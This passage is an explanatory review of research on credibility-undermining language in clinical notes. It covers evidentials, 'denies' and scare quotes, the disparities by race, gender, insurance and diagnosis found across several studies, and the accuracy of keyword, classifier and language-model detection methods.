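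This guidance is strong evidence against the idea that attribution in itself dismisses the patient. Isaac and Enos chose "states" and "reports" because they wanted these women to be believed. They also treated the two words as equally suitable, whereas the 2021 clinic study counts "states" as a judgment word.

The guidance is limited as evidence about ordinary notes because it draws on legal experience, not tests of how medical readers react. A judge weighing evidence wants to know exactly who said what, but a night doctor skimming a chart to find out what is wrong with the patient may take "states" as a reason for caution. Isaac and Enos do offer a rule that would help both readers. If what the clinician sees conflicts with what the patient says, the clinician should write down the reason for the difference. This puts any doubt in the open, where another clinician, a lawyer or the patient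 can challenge it.

### The argument over "denies"

"Denies" has attracted more criticism than any other common attribution. Sykes and Nichols (2015), in *There Is No Denying It, Our Medical Language Needs an Update*, describe a seminar for eleven medical students on how to present a case. A student introduces a 74-year-old woman who is "complaining of chest pain", "denies shortness of breath" and "recently failed chemotherapy". When the group meets her, she is understandably worried about her sore chest, feels she is breathing normally, and has had a treatment that did not work.

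Sykes and Nichols, both physicians, object that "denies" makes patients sound as though they would confess under cross-examination. They also point to psychiatry, where denial means refusing to accept an unpleasant truth, and conclude that the word reveals distrust. But they say that a doctor does not doubt a patient who reports no rash or weight loss, and the word can't reveal distrust that the doctor doesn't feel. It can still suggest distrust to a patient who reads it, which is a separate, good reason to avoid it. They also say that students copy the word from senior doctors without thinking about its effects, which is another reason not to treat it as a sign of what the writer believes. The students in the seminar were unconvinced that the word needed to be dropped.

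The age of "denies" doesn't make it neutral, though some defend it as tradition. Sykes and Nichols trace the medical use of "complain", "deny" and "fail" back more than 300 years, and say that early uses of "deny" almost always concerned patients who did not admit to alcoholism or venereal disease. One of their examples is an 1830 case report that Lee and colleagues also cite as evidence of the tradition. So "denies" seems to have entered medical writing as a way to express suspicion, and doctors have since extended it to almost any question a patient answers with no.

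Anspach thought "denies" always cast some doubt, but she found doctors using the word mainly in three situations. They used it about habits that might harm the patient or her baby, such as drinking, where it suggested that she might be hiding something. They used it about allergies, where Anspach suspected that it protected the doctor, because the fault would lie with the patient's account if she later reacted to a drug. They also used it when a patient lacked symptoms that usually accompany the ones she had mentioned.

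All three uses appear in the resident's summary of the pregnant woman with sickle cell trait. The summary uses "denies" six times, for ruptured membranes, trauma, allergies, urinary symptoms, vaginal discharge or breast tenderness, and finally "tobacco, alcohol, coffee, or tea". A program would count all six as the same. A human reader might suspect doubt in the last one, but the resident may just have been working down a list of standard questions.

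### Two uses of quotation marks

Quotation marks can also serve opposite purposes. Medical students learn to quote a main symptom, such as "urinating all day", to keep the patient's voice in the record, but a commentary on the website of AcademyHealth, a US organization for health services researchers, argues that doctors have strayed far from that aim. It says that many quotations in medical records add no useful detail and often express disapproval, imply that the patient is wrong or draw attention to unsophisticated speech. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Words, Do No Harm* (2023) cites a note about a patient whose bandage got "a li'l wet". The spelling imitates the patient's accent but adds no information about the wound.

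Psychiatrists have a stronger reason to quote than most doctors, because a patient's exact words can be evidence for a diagnosis. *Words From the Patient's Mouth* (Fadus, 2019) gives the example of a patient who says that the "FBI is monitoring me through the Wi-Fi". Quoting this conveys the depth of the psychosis better than writing "paranoid delusions". But Fadus sees little value in quoting a patient who says their pain is "still a 10", because the quotation adds nothing to the number and may make readers suspicious. Fadus notes that quotation marks around a transgender patient's chosen name, as in Joseph ("Emma"), can look like contempt, and that "preferred name: Emma" avoids this.

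Records from a large mental health service in South London fit the idea that psychiatrists quote patients partly for diagnosis. Jayasinghe, Velupillai and Stewart (2021), in *Quoted text in the mental healthcare electronic record*, found quotations in the records of 75 percent of patients with schizophrenia and related disorders, compared with 25 percent of those with anxiety, stress-related and similar conditions. Some of this gap probably comes from differences in how much care patients received, since those with more appointments were much more likely to have been quoted. More than a quarter of the quotations were a single word, which is often too little to show whether the clinician meant it as a scare quote.

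An exact quotation can also be unfair. *Using Patient Quotations in Chart Notes* (Schuman, 2023), a paper for hospital ethicists, argues that people quote because it seems to prevent misinterpretation, but that quoting is not always appropriate. Schuman gave the medical writer Stacey Kusterbeck the example of a relative who says, "None of you care about my family member." Without an account of what led up to it, the line makes the relative look hostile, and other clinicians may copy it from note to note for years. Whoever chose that sentence from a long and painful conversation is responsible for the impression it gives.

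Piscitello, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Clinicians Use Quotations in Goals of Care Notes?*, read 1,003 notes from 14 US hospitals about what seriously ill patients want from treatment, and found quotations in 32 percent. Some quotations clearly convey the patient's own view. One woman, asked how she thought things stood, said it "feels like they are hiding from me", meaning her clinicians, and a paraphrase would have softened the criticism. Others are harder to interpret. When a note says that a husband or son hopes to work for "a cure", the quotation marks may show that these were his words or signal that the doctor thinks there is no cure, and they could easily do both.

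Specialists in palliative care, which focuses on comfort and quality of life in serious illness, used quotations in 38 percent of their notes, compared with 21 percent for other clinicians. Piscitello and colleagues suggest that palliative training encourages clinicians to record patients' values accurately. They also suggest that hospitals may call in these specialists when families and doctors disagree, and that the specialists may then use quotations to distance themselves from what the family says. Piscitello and colleagues did not ask the clinicians what they intended, so their study can't distinguish between the two explanations.

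### From single sentences to comparisons between groups

Doctors can write "reports pain since Tuesday" whether they believe the patient, doubt the patient, or are writing out of habit. The rest of the note sometimes helps show which, for instance when the doctor gives a reason for doubt, but most notes contain no such clue. Asking the doctor would not settle it either, because the researchers mainly suspect unconscious bias, which the doctor could not report.

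Doctors may write "reports" and "denies" only out of habit, so researchers compare how often the words appear in notes about different groups of patients. If habit were the only reason, doctors should use them about as often for Black patients as for White patients with similar illnesses. Lee and colleagues also checked for general differences in writing style by counting words such as "a" and "the", and found no difference by race. The 2021 clinic study argued that uses of evidentials that express no doubt should be spread evenly between the groups, which would make a real difference harder to find, so any gap that still appeared probably underestimated the bias.

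That step assumes that only bias could make the innocent uses uneven, but the study of goals-of-care notes suggests another possible cause. Quotations appeared in 41 percent of notes about Black patients and 30 percent of notes about White patients. Much of the difference came from quotations of relatives who wanted treatment to prolong life, which appeared in 6 percent of notes about Black patients and 2 percent of notes about White patients. Doctors who think further treatment is futile may be putting these families' hopes in scare quotes. It's also possible that more of the Black patients' families asked for such treatment, which would give doctors more requests to quote.

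The same problem affects "denies", because doctors write it mostly after asking a question. If they ask Black patients about alcohol and drugs more often than they ask White patients, "denies" will appear more often in Black patients' notes even if the doctors believe every answer. Prejudice could well explain the extra questions, but it would be prejudice about how patients behave, not necessarily about whether they tell the truth.

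## Whose notes contain these words, and how often?

Efforts to count these words began with sickle cell disease. Mary Catherine Beach, a physician and bioethicist at Johns Hopkins, and Somnath Saha, an internist, noticed that doctors and nurses signaled disbelief when they wrote about these patients' pain, according to Hopkins Medicine's *Physicians More Likely to Doubt Black Patients* (2021). Beach had been looking for ways to improve pain treatment and communication between patients and clinicians. Some patients told her that clinicians questioned how bad their pain was and whether to believe them. She was "stunned", according to AJMC's *Practical Implications of Racial Bias in Electronic Health Care Records* (2025), and suspected that Black patients with other illnesses were doubted too.

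Beach and Saha could not test that suspicion with sickle cell records. Nearly all of these patients are Black and many take opioids, so a doctor who doubts one of them could be reacting to the patient's race or to the opioid use. They needed notes about Black and White patients with ordinary illnesses.

### Black and White patients

The researchers worked with a linguist and a computer scientist to study notes that doctors in one academic internal medicine clinic wrote in 2017 about Black or White patients. The sample had 9,251 notes by 165 doctors about 3,374 patients, 74 percent of them Black. A program counted the evidentials in each note and checked whether the note contained any judgment words or quotation marks.

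Notes about Black patients had on average 1.52 more evidentials than notes about White patients. For judgment words and quotation marks, the researchers calculated odds ratios, which most of the later studies also use. The odds of a word are the number of notes that contain it divided by the number that don't, so a word in 20 notes out of 100 has odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. The odds of a judgment word were 1.56 times as high in notes about Black patients as in notes about White patients, and the odds of quotation marks were 1.94 times as high.

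These gaps shrank when the researchers accounted for doctors writing many notes and some patients having several. The difference in evidentials fell from 1.52 to 0.32 per note, or about one extra "reports" or "denies" in every three notes. The odds ratio fell to 1.25 for judgment words and 1.48 for quotation marks. All of the shrinkage came from differences between doctors: some used these words more with all their patients, and Black patients were more likely to see those doctors. The remaining gap for judgment words could be close to zero, because its 95 percent confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 1.02 to 1.53.

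Notes from one clinic with 165 doctors may reflect that clinic's own habits. Lee and colleagues analyzed 54,936 admission notes that 1,249 clinicians wrote between 2018 and early 2023 at three hospitals of one academic health system in the northeastern United States. Hospital clinicians are busier than those in a clinic and are often meeting the patient for the first time. Notes about Black and White patients each made up a little under half of the total.

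At least one word from the list appeared in 71.0 percent of the notes. That high share is not very surprising, since the list includes "reports" and "denies" and the typical note ran to about 1,500 words.

Lee and colleagues adjusted for the patient's age, sex, language, marital status, insurance and other illnesses, and for the habits of individual clinicians. After these adjustments, the odds that a note contained a listed word were 1.21 times as high for Black patients as for White patients (interval 1.14 to 1.28). An odds ratio exaggerates the difference between groups when the outcome is common. For example, if 69 percent of notes about White patients contained a listed word, a ratio of 1.21 would mean that about 73 percent of notes about Black patients did.

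The researchers also report a ratio of 1.41 for evidentials alone and 1.27 for "claims" and "believes". These numbers are hard to reconcile with the overall ratio of 1.21. At most 517 of the notes contained "claims" or "believes", so the notes with any listed word are almost exactly the same as the notes with any evidential, and the two ratios should be almost equal. The researchers added the split by type of word after their main analysis, so 1.21 is safer to rely on.

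In the largest study, Beach and colleagues analyzed 13,065,081 notes that 12,027 clinicians wrote about 1,537,587 patients between January 2016 and October 2023. The notes came from emergency medicine, internal medicine, surgery, and obstetrics and gynecology at five hospitals and many outpatient practices in the mid-Atlantic region. The study excluded ambiguous words. A program trained on hand-labeled examples searched for explicit terms such as "claims" and "poor historian", and used the context to classify whether each one bore on the patient's credibility.

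In total, 106,523 notes, or 0.82 percent, contained language that undermined the patient's credibility. These included 53,616 of the 7,439,604 notes about White patients and 45,536 of the 4,162,957 notes about Black patients, or about 7 and 11 per 1,000. The paper prints slightly higher percentages, 0.76 and 1.18, which do not match its own counts and totals. The table below gives the rates for all four groups, with odds ratios compared with White patients in parentheses. The odds ratios are adjusted for age, gender, insurance, use of an interpreter, substance use disorder, severe mental illness, department and type of clinician.

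| Language in the note, per 1,000 notes | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any that undermines credibility | 7.2 | 10.9 (1.29) | 5.6 (0.99) | 4.3 (0.85) |
| Questions sincerity ("claims", "insists" and similar) | 4.2 | 6.5 (1.16) | 3.3 (0.88) | 2.2 (0.74) |
| Questions competence ("poor historian" and similar) | 3.3 | 5.6 (1.50) | 3.3 (1.20) | 2.4 (0.95) |
| Supports competence ("good historian" and similar) | 2.7 | 2.0 (0.82) | 4.1 (0.95) | 3.0 (1.30) |

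With so many notes, even a tiny difference would be statistically significant, so the size of the gap matters more than its significance. Clinicians undermined the patient's credibility in about 4 more of every 1,000 notes for Black patients than for White patients. The difference is small for any single visit, but patients accumulate notes. Over nearly eight years, clinicians wrote about 106 such notes for every 1,000 Black patients and 61 for every 1,000 White patients. Some patients had several, so the share of patients affected is smaller than these figures suggest.

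Beach and colleagues call the words they counted "the tip of an iceberg", but their count cannot show how much more doubt there is or whether the racial gap is the same in the doubt they did not measure.

Before adjustment, the odds ratio for Black patients was 1.65 for words that cast doubt on sincerity, such as "claims", and 1.46 for words that cast doubt on competence, such as "poor historian". After adjustment for age, insurance, diagnosis and place of care, the odds ratio was 1.16 for sincerity and 1.50 for competence. Most of the sincerity gap was therefore associated with those factors, but the competence gap was not. This suggests that the extra doubt clinicians record about Black patients concerns their ability to give a good account of themselves more than their honesty.

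The researchers found that each term that undermines credibility was more likely to appear in notes about Black patients than in notes about everyone else, except terms for drug seeking or narcotic seeking, which were less likely. They suspect that clinicians avoid the drug-seeking terms for Black patients because they know the stereotype. If so, clinicians can learn to keep a loaded phrase out of a note without necessarily changing what they believe, and a low count of such phrases is weak evidence that they trust the patient.

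A fourth analysis found no clear gap between Black and White patients in the use of doubt words. Walker, Love and colleagues (2025), in *Application of CARE-SD text classifier tools*, studied the notes of 11,630 patients in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. They looked for "doubt markers" such as "claimed", "insists", "adamant" and "allegedly", again with a program that judged each sentence in context. Notes about Black patients contained doubt markers 1.06 times as often as notes about White patients, with an interval from 0.88 to 1.27. They did contain more stigmatizing labels (1.16 times as many), a separate category that includes words like "noncompliant".

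Walker and colleagues did not adjust for other differences between patients, so the fairer comparison for their Boston result is the unadjusted ratio for sincerity words in the thirteen million notes. That ratio was 1.65, well above the top of the Boston interval, although the Boston result is compatible with the adjusted ratio of 1.16. Either the Boston clinicians treated Black and White patients more alike in this respect, or something about intensive care hides the gap. Many patients there are too ill to give any account that a clinician could doubt. The numbers are also small. Only 945 patients were Black, and there was an average of 0.09 doubt markers per patient, or about a thousand in all, 29 of them for a single patient.

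Intensive care cannot be the whole explanation. Lee and colleagues found an odds ratio of 1.22 for Black patients in their own intensive care units, almost the same as in the rest of their hospitals. But that figure comes mostly from the words "reports" and "denies", which Walker and colleagues did not count.

### Hispanic and Asian patients

The results for Hispanic and Asian patients differ from those for Black patients, which suggests that clinicians do not doubt every minority group more than White patients. In the thirteen million notes, Hispanic patients had about the same adjusted odds as White patients of language that undermined their credibility, and Asian patients had lower odds. In the Boston intensive care notes, Asian patients had fewer than half as many doubt markers as White patients. The rate for Hispanic patients was also lower, but the interval included the possibility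 of no difference.

The overall figure for Hispanic patients combines two opposite results. Clinicians were less likely to question their sincerity than White patients' (0.88) but more likely to question their competence (1.20). The second result appeared only after adjustment, mainly for age. Beach and colleagues suggest it may reflect language barriers among older Hispanic patients. The analysis accounted for interpreter use, which clinicians recorded for 41 percent of the notes about Hispanic patients, but many people who speak some English struggle to describe an illness in it without an interpreter.

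Clinicians were also less likely to write "good historian" about Black patients than about White patients, and more likely to write it about Asian patients. Beach and colleagues suggest that some clinicians expect a patient who looks foreign to give a poor history, and so remark on it when the patient speaks clearly. A clinician who expects a good history has no reason to note it. This explanation is a guess, since nobody asked the clinicians, but the higher rate of praise for Asian patients could come from a stereotype rather than simply from trust.

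The raw rate of "good historian" was highest for Hispanic patients, at 4.1 per 1,000 notes, but the adjusted odds ratio showed no clear difference from White patients. Even before adjustment for patient characteristics, the odds ratio was 0.89 in the researchers' model, which groups notes by the same clinician about the same patient. The raw rate may be high because a few clinicians repeated the phrase in many notes about the same patients.

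### Gender, and gender combined with race

The evidence on gender is more limited and mixed. In the 2021 clinic study, doctors used evidentials and judgment words about equally often for men and women. They were more likely to use quotation marks in notes about women, with an odds ratio of 1.22 after allowing for repeated notes. In the Boston intensive care study, men's notes had 1.25 times as many doubt markers as women's. Walker and colleagues suggest that men there may have had more admissions related to alcohol or drugs, which tend to be described with such words.

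Neither of the first two studies found a larger racial gap among women in the words they counted, though doctors might still doubt Black women in particular. In the clinic study, the gap in evidentials between Black and White patients was slightly larger among men (0.42 per note) than women (0.32). Lee and colleagues found no sign that the racial gap depended on sex.

In 2023, Andrews and colleagues reached a much stronger conclusion, that injustice in the notes shows up only when researchers look at race and gender together. They used four word lists (evidential, judgment, negative and stigmatizing) and the same Boston database, with 32,864 patients in eight groups, such as Black women and Asian men.

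The first of their method's two steps counts a patient as having suffered testimonial injustice if the patient's rate exceeds a tenth of the highest rate for any patient. That fraction is arbitrary, and using the maximum also lets one patient affect who else is counted. If one patient's notes averaged 20 evidentials each, everyone with an average above 2 would count as wronged. Had that patient gone to another hospital, the cutoff would have been lower and many more people would have crossed it.

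In the second step, Andrews and colleagues compared groups. When they looked at race alone or gender alone, they used a test that two groups pass if the rate in one is more than 80 percent of the rate in the other, and every comparison passed. When they combined race and gender, they switched to a test that requires the two rates to be within about 1 percent of each other. They compared all 28 pairs of the eight combined groups on four word lists, and 110 of the 112 comparisons failed. A 5 percent gap between any two groups would pass the first test and fail the second. The researchers give the tighter limit as one reason for the difference in results, and it probably explains most of the difference.

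The tests also differed on which group was worst off. The strict test first ranked White men and women as the most disadvantaged, which the researchers attributed to the much larger number of records about White patients. When they sampled 500 records from each group, Black women ranked worst off overall. A third test, which accounts for group size, flagged 69 of the 112 comparisons and ranked Black men as worst off for judgment words, whereas the sampled data had ranked Black women as worst off.

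A simpler comparison is to divide the word totals in the 2023 study's appendix by the number of patients it lists in each group, which gives rough averages. Black women's notes had about 8.8 evidentials per 100 records and White women's had 7.3, while Black men's had 7.7 and White men's had 6.5. Black patients' averages were thus about a fifth higher than White patients' among both women and men. Latina women had the highest average, at 10.5. For judgment words, Black men and Black women were almost level (4.6 and 4.5), slightly above White women (4.1) and White men (3.9). The researchers ran no significance tests, so some of these differences may be due to chance. But the averages look much more like a racial gap that is similar for men and women than like an injustice that appears only when race and gender are considered together.

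In a follow-up study, *See Me, Believe Me*, Andrews, Ohannessian and Zheleva (2024) investigated which patient characteristics lead to these words. They applied causal discovery to 41,886 patients from the same database. This technique starts with possible links between variables and removes those that the statistical patterns in the data do not support. The researchers classified patients as marginalized by race if they were Black or Latino, by gender if they were female, and by age if they were 15 or younger or 65 or older. They also replaced the earlier cutoff, counting a patient as having suffered injustice if their notes fell in the top tenth for any of the four word lists. The new cutoff no longer depends on a single extreme patient, but it guarantees that at least a tenth of patients will count as wronged, however respectfully their doctors write.

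The resulting diagram has direct links from race and age to judgment words, but none from gender. The accompanying regressions show the direction of these links. Black or Latino patients had roughly 1.9 times the odds of being in the top tenth for judgment words. Children and patients over 65 had roughly 0.7 times the odds, even though the researchers classified them as marginalized by age. Gender made almost no difference.

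Once the analysis included marital status, religion and insurance, race seemed to act partly through insurance. The remaining direct links were from age to judgment words and evidentials, and from race to stigmatizing words. The link from race to judgment words is not listed among them. These results are a reason not to treat the first diagram as settled, and to examine insurance in its own right.

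The 2024 study also shows how much the count depends on the word list. Andrews and colleagues added five synonyms for each word on their lists and counted 9,353,867 "unjust" terms, an average of more than 220 per patient. Walker and colleagues used the same database and found an average of fewer than one doubt marker or stigmatizing label per patient.

### Insurance, housing and diagnosis

In several studies, the gaps between rich and poor patients, or between patients with different diagnoses, are much wider than the gap between Black and White patients. In the Boston intensive care notes, patients with government insurance, which includes Medicare for older people and Medicaid for people on low incomes, had 2.32 times as many doubt markers as patients with private insurance. Uninsured patients had 4.94 times as many. Only 107 patients were uninsured, so the estimate is imprecise, but even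 the low end of its interval (2.69 to 8.25) is well above 1.

The same study found large differences by diagnosis. Patients with opioid use disorder had 3.80 times as many doubt markers in their notes as patients without it. The ratio was 2.40 for symptomatic HIV, 2.14 for obesity, 2.06 for anxiety, and 4.34 for the 56 patients who had attempted suicide. Walker and colleagues note that clinicians may attribute statements to patients more carefully in psychiatric cases because they fear legal trouble, which would produce more distancing words without more disbelief. They analyzed each characteristic separately, so the study cannot show how much of the insurance gap comes from uninsured patients having more of these diagnoses, or how much of the diagnosis gaps comes from patients with these diagnoses being uninsured more often.

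Apakama, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied a larger and more recent sample in *Identifying and Characterizing Bias at Scale in Clinical Notes*. They had the large language model GPT-4 look for biased language in 50,000 notes from New York emergency departments in 2023, one for each patient. It flagged 6.5 percent of the notes for bias of some kind and 4.0 percent for "discrediting" language, which undermines the patient's credibility. The discrediting rate is about five times the rate that Beach and colleagues found, perhaps because GPT-4 could flag doubt in any wording and perhaps because emergency notes contain more of it.

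The group comparisons cover all biased language, not only words that cast doubt on what patients report. GPT-4 flagged 8.3 percent of notes about Black patients, 6.0 percent for White patients and 3.4 percent for Asian patients. It flagged 27.0 percent of notes about homeless patients and 5.5 percent for everyone else. The rate was 8.9 percent for patients on Medicaid and 3.3 percent for those with commercial insurance. For patients who came in because of substance use, it was 32.2 percent. Apakama and colleagues did not adjust any of these comparisons for the other patient characteristics.

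Some notes about homeless patients and drug users describe difficult encounters, and GPT-4 counted phrases such as "disrespectful yelling and cursing" as stigmatizing. These figures therefore mix the clinician's attitude with what happened during the encounter. One flagged passage suggested that homeless patients do not have real medical complaints. This comes much closer to Fricker's idea of testimonial injustice, because it discounts what a whole group says about their bodies.

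Notes about transgender and nonbinary patients also have high rates of such language. Xue, Chayko and Singh (2026), in *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records*, read 366 notes about these patients and 388 about others from a newer version of the Boston database. They found language that questions the patient's credibility or portrays the patient as obstinate in 23.2 percent of the notes about transgender and nonbinary patients and 12.4 percent of the others. After adjustment for age, race and language, the odds ratio was 2.12. The odds ratio for Black patients compared with White patients was almost the same, at 2.14. They identified transgender and nonbinary patients by searching for words such as "transgender", so the sample leaves out patients whose notes never mention their identity. Their category also includes "threatening staff", which is not a judgment about whether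 the patient is telling the truth.

There is still little evidence on credibility language for sickle cell disease, where the research began. The Boston database had only 25 such patients. Its rate ratio for doubt markers was 1.54, but the interval runs from 0.26 to 4.75, so the markers could be much less or much more common in these patients' notes. *Negative Descriptors of Patients With Sickle Cell Disease* (Wesevich, Vangelatos and colleagues, 2026) had 243 patients at the University of Chicago, but it counted negative descriptors such as "refuse", "noncompliant" and "angry" rather than doubt markers. At least one of these words appeared in 15 percent of notes about patients with sickle cell disease, compared with 14 percent for patients with opioid use disorder, 7 percent for Black patients without sickle cell disease and 3 percent for non-Black patients with none of these conditions.

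Wesevich and colleagues conclude that bias against these patients may have more to do with opioids than with race or chronic pain. Their comparison among Black patients complicates this a little, because patients with sickle cell disease had about half the odds of a negative word compared with those with opioid use disorder, but about twice the odds compared with those with chronic pain. The starting list included one word that bears directly on credibility, "exaggerate", and it did not appear in any note about a sickle cell patient. That doesn't contradict what Beach and Saha saw, since a clinician can doubt a patient's pain without accusing the patient of exaggerating, but it does mean nobody has yet measured, in a sample of useful size, how often such doubt occurs.

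### Which clinicians write the words

The two studies that compare professions had opposite results for nurses and physicians. In the Boston intensive care notes, nurses used doubt markers 1.46 times as often as physicians, and social workers used them 5.27 times as often. In the New York emergency notes, GPT-4 flagged 9.4 percent of physicians' notes for biased language and about half that percentage of nurses' notes.

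The professions write different things in different places, which could explain both results. Walker and colleagues suggest that nurses spend more time with patients and face more of their anger, and that staff lower in the hierarchy may feel pressure to go along with the team's view of a patient. The explanation for social workers may be simpler, since much of what they record is what patients and relatives say about homes, money and family quarrels, and they often have to record conflicting accounts.

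The large Hopkins study excluded nurses because templates fill most of their notes. It included doctors in training, who wrote 21 percent of the notes about Black patients and 14 percent of those about White patients. The emergency department produced 17.6 percent of the notes about Black patients and 9.5 percent of those about White patients. The adjusted odds ratios account for both differences.

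In New York, overnight shifts had a higher rate of flagged notes than day shifts (9.6 against 5.3 percent). Tired clinicians may fall back on stereotypes, which would fit Kidd and Carel's argument about rushed care, but patients who come to an emergency department overnight also differ from those who come during the day.

### The studies side by side

The columns below do not all measure the same thing, so a ratio of 1.2 for "reports" and "denies" can mean something very different about doubt than a ratio of 1.2 for "poor historian".

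| Study | Notes | Language counted | Black compared with White patients | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 clinic study | 9,251 notes, one clinic, 2017 | Evidentials, judgment words, quotation marks | 0.32 more evidentials per note; odds ratio 1.25 for judgment words, 1.48 for quotation marks | More quotation marks for women (1.22) |
| Lee and colleagues | 54,936 admission notes, three hospitals, 2018–2023 | 13 terms, mostly evidentials, in 71.0% of notes | Odds ratio 1.21 | Racial gap similar for men and women |
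| Beach and colleagues, 2025 | 13,065,081 notes, one health system, 2016–2023 | Explicit credibility terms, in 0.82% of notes | Odds ratio 1.29 (sincerity 1.16, competence 1.50) | Hispanic 0.99, Asian 0.85 |
| Walker and colleagues | 11,630 intensive care patients, 2001–2012 | Doubt markers, 0.09 per patient | Rate ratio 1.06 (0.88 to 1.27), unadjusted | Men 1.25, uninsured 4.94, opioid use disorder 3.80 |
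| Andrews and colleagues, 2023 | 32,864 patients, same database | Four word lists, with an arbitrary 10% cutoff | No gap by race alone on a loose test | 110 of 112 comparisons of race and gender combined failed a strict test |
| Andrews and colleagues, 2024 | 41,886 patients, same database | Four expanded lists, top tenth of patients | Black or Latino: roughly 1.9 times the odds for judgment words | Lower odds for children and over-65s |
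| Apakama and colleagues | 50,000 emergency notes, 2023 | Discrediting language, in 4.0% of notes | Any biased language: 8.3% against 6.0%, unadjusted | Homeless patients 27.0%, others 5.5% |
| Xue and colleagues | 754 hospital notes | Credibility and obstinacy, marked by hand | Odds ratio 2.14 | Transgender and nonbinary patients 23.2%, others 12.4% |

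## Can the counts be trusted?

The largest study of credibility language used a program to search thirteen million notes. Every such program sometimes counts an ordinary sentence as expressing doubt or misses one that does. These errors matter most if they are more common in notes about one racial group than another, because the counts could then differ even if clinicians doubted both groups equally.

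### How a word becomes a data point

The simplest method is string matching. Researchers list the forms of a word, such as "denies", "denied" and "denying", and a program records whether any of them appears in a note, or how many times. The program ignores the word's meaning in context, so it counts both "he insists he has stopped drinking", which casts doubt on the patient, and "he insists on being seen by a cardiologist", which does not.

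To limit such errors, researchers check some of the matches by hand. Lee and colleagues drew 25 random uses of each term, and three team members independently judged whether each use fit the definition. They kept the term if at least 80 percent of those uses fit. Otherwise, they refined the search and checked again, and dropped the term if it still fell short.

Twenty-five uses is a small sample. If 20 of them fit, the true rate could plausibly be from about 60 to 90 percent. The samples also came from Boston intensive care notes written between 2001 and 2012. Lee and colleagues did not repeat the check on their own admission notes, which clinicians at other hospitals wrote years later.

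A larger problem is that the three team members judged only whether a word named the source of a statement or marked how certain it was. By that test, "the patient reports numbness" passes and "lab reports" fails. The word "reports" could have scored 100 percent even if none of the writers doubted their patients. The 80 percent cut-off therefore gives some assurance that the program counted attributions, but not that those attributions expressed doubt.

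### Classifiers that use the context

A classifier is a program that learns from examples people have labeled. Harrigian, Zirikly and colleagues (2023), in *Characterization of Stigmatizing Language in Medical Records*, developed the approach that Beach's team later used on the thirteen million notes. They searched for keywords, cut out each match with up to ten words on either side, and labeled 5,201 of these excerpts from Johns Hopkins and 5,043 from the Boston hospital.

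The annotators gave each use of "claims", "insists", "adamant" and their variants one of three labels. "Disbelief" meant that the writer doubted the patient's account, "difficult" meant that the writer portrayed the patient as stubborn or demanding, and "exclude" covered everything else, such as insurance claims. Their agreement score was 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. After seeing high agreement on the first batch of Boston excerpts, Harrigian and colleagues had one person label later batches alone.

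Their labels show how much the words differ. The table gives the share of excerpts that the annotators marked as disbelief.

| Word | Johns Hopkins | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| claims | 133 of 147 (90%) | 178 of 186 (96%) |
| insists | 57 of 87 (66%) | 59 of 81 (73%) |
| adamant | 60 of 210 (29%) | 48 of 158 (30%) |
| insisted | 16 of 91 (18%) | 33 of 201 (16%) |

"Claims" almost always signals doubt. "Adamant" usually, but not always, portrays the patient as stubborn, yet the 2021 clinic study counted every use as a judgment word. The tense of "insist" also matters, perhaps because clinicians use the past tense to record demands, as in "insisted on going home".

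Harrigian and colleagues measured accuracy with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the program's flags that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Averaged over the three labels, their best classifier scored 0.89 on the Hopkins excerpts and 0.78 on the Boston ones. A rule that ignored context and gave each keyword its most common label scored 0.67 and 0.55, so using the surrounding words improves accuracy a great deal.

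Classifiers trained at one hospital did worse on notes from the other. The Hopkins classifier scored 0.70 on the Boston excerpts. It often misread statements about relatives, which are common in intensive care because many patients there cannot speak for themselves. This should be a smaller problem for Beach and colleagues, who worked mostly within the Hopkins system and report an overall accuracy of 92 percent.

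The Boston intensive care study, which found no clear racial gap in doubt markers, relied on a different classifier. In *CARE-SD*, Walker, Thorne and colleagues (2024) began with six words, such as "claimed" and "allegedly". They expanded the list to 58 using a language model and a program that finds words with similar meanings. A search of 18 million sentences produced 3,856 matches, and two annotators labeled 1,000 of them. They agreed on 87 percent of the 100 sentences both labeled.

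Only 310 of the 1,000 sentences expressed doubt, so counting every match to this list as doubt would have been wrong more than two thirds of the time. The best classifier labeled about 86 percent of the sentences correctly, but a program that always answered "no doubt" would have been correct for about 69 percent. The classifier was correct for 86 percent of the sentences it flagged, but it missed 29 percent of the sentences that expressed doubt.

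Scare quotes were much harder for the programs to identify. The annotators judged that 207 of 1,000 sentences with quotations contained them. The best program found 30 percent of these, and most of the sentences it flagged had no scare quotes. The 2021 clinic study counted all quotation marks, and its widest adjusted racial gap was in their use. If scare quotes were as rare in that clinic as in the Boston notes, most of the quotation marks it counted were ordinary quotation.

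The two teams also defined doubt differently. Walker and colleagues labeled a sentence about a patient "insisting on making phone calls" as doubt. Under Harrigian's scheme it would count as "difficult", because nobody questions whether the patient wants to use the phone. Two classifiers can therefore each agree well with their own annotators and still count different things.

### Detection with large language models

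Large language models can detect stigmatizing language with few or no labeled examples. Chen, Alfred and Cohen (2025), in *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning*, tested how well several models could classify Harrigian's Boston excerpts as stigmatizing or not. The best F1 score was 0.858 with no examples and 0.901 with 32, compared with 0.931 for a conventional classifier trained on 3,543 examples. Because 64 percent of the excerpts were stigmatizing, labeling all of them as stigmatizing would have scored 0.78.

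Chen and colleagues used small models that ran locally because the data agreement for the Boston notes barred them from sending the notes to commercial cloud models. The strongest current models would probably do better.

A detector's performance depends heavily on how rare its target is. Sethi, Caskey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, trained a model to find stigmatizing terms about addiction, such as "alcohol abuse". On notes from a second hospital system, the model scored 0.978 when the researchers made half of the sample stigmatizing, but 0.759 when they used all 288,130 notes, of which 0.72 percent were stigmatizing.

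The drop occurs because stigmatizing notes are rare. In 100,000 notes at that rate, 720 are stigmatizing and 99,280 are not. A detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of the ordinary notes produces 993 false alarms, more than the 720 real cases. Beach and colleagues were also looking for something rare, but they searched for keywords first, so their classifier had to judge only passages that already contained a word like "claims", where doubt is common.

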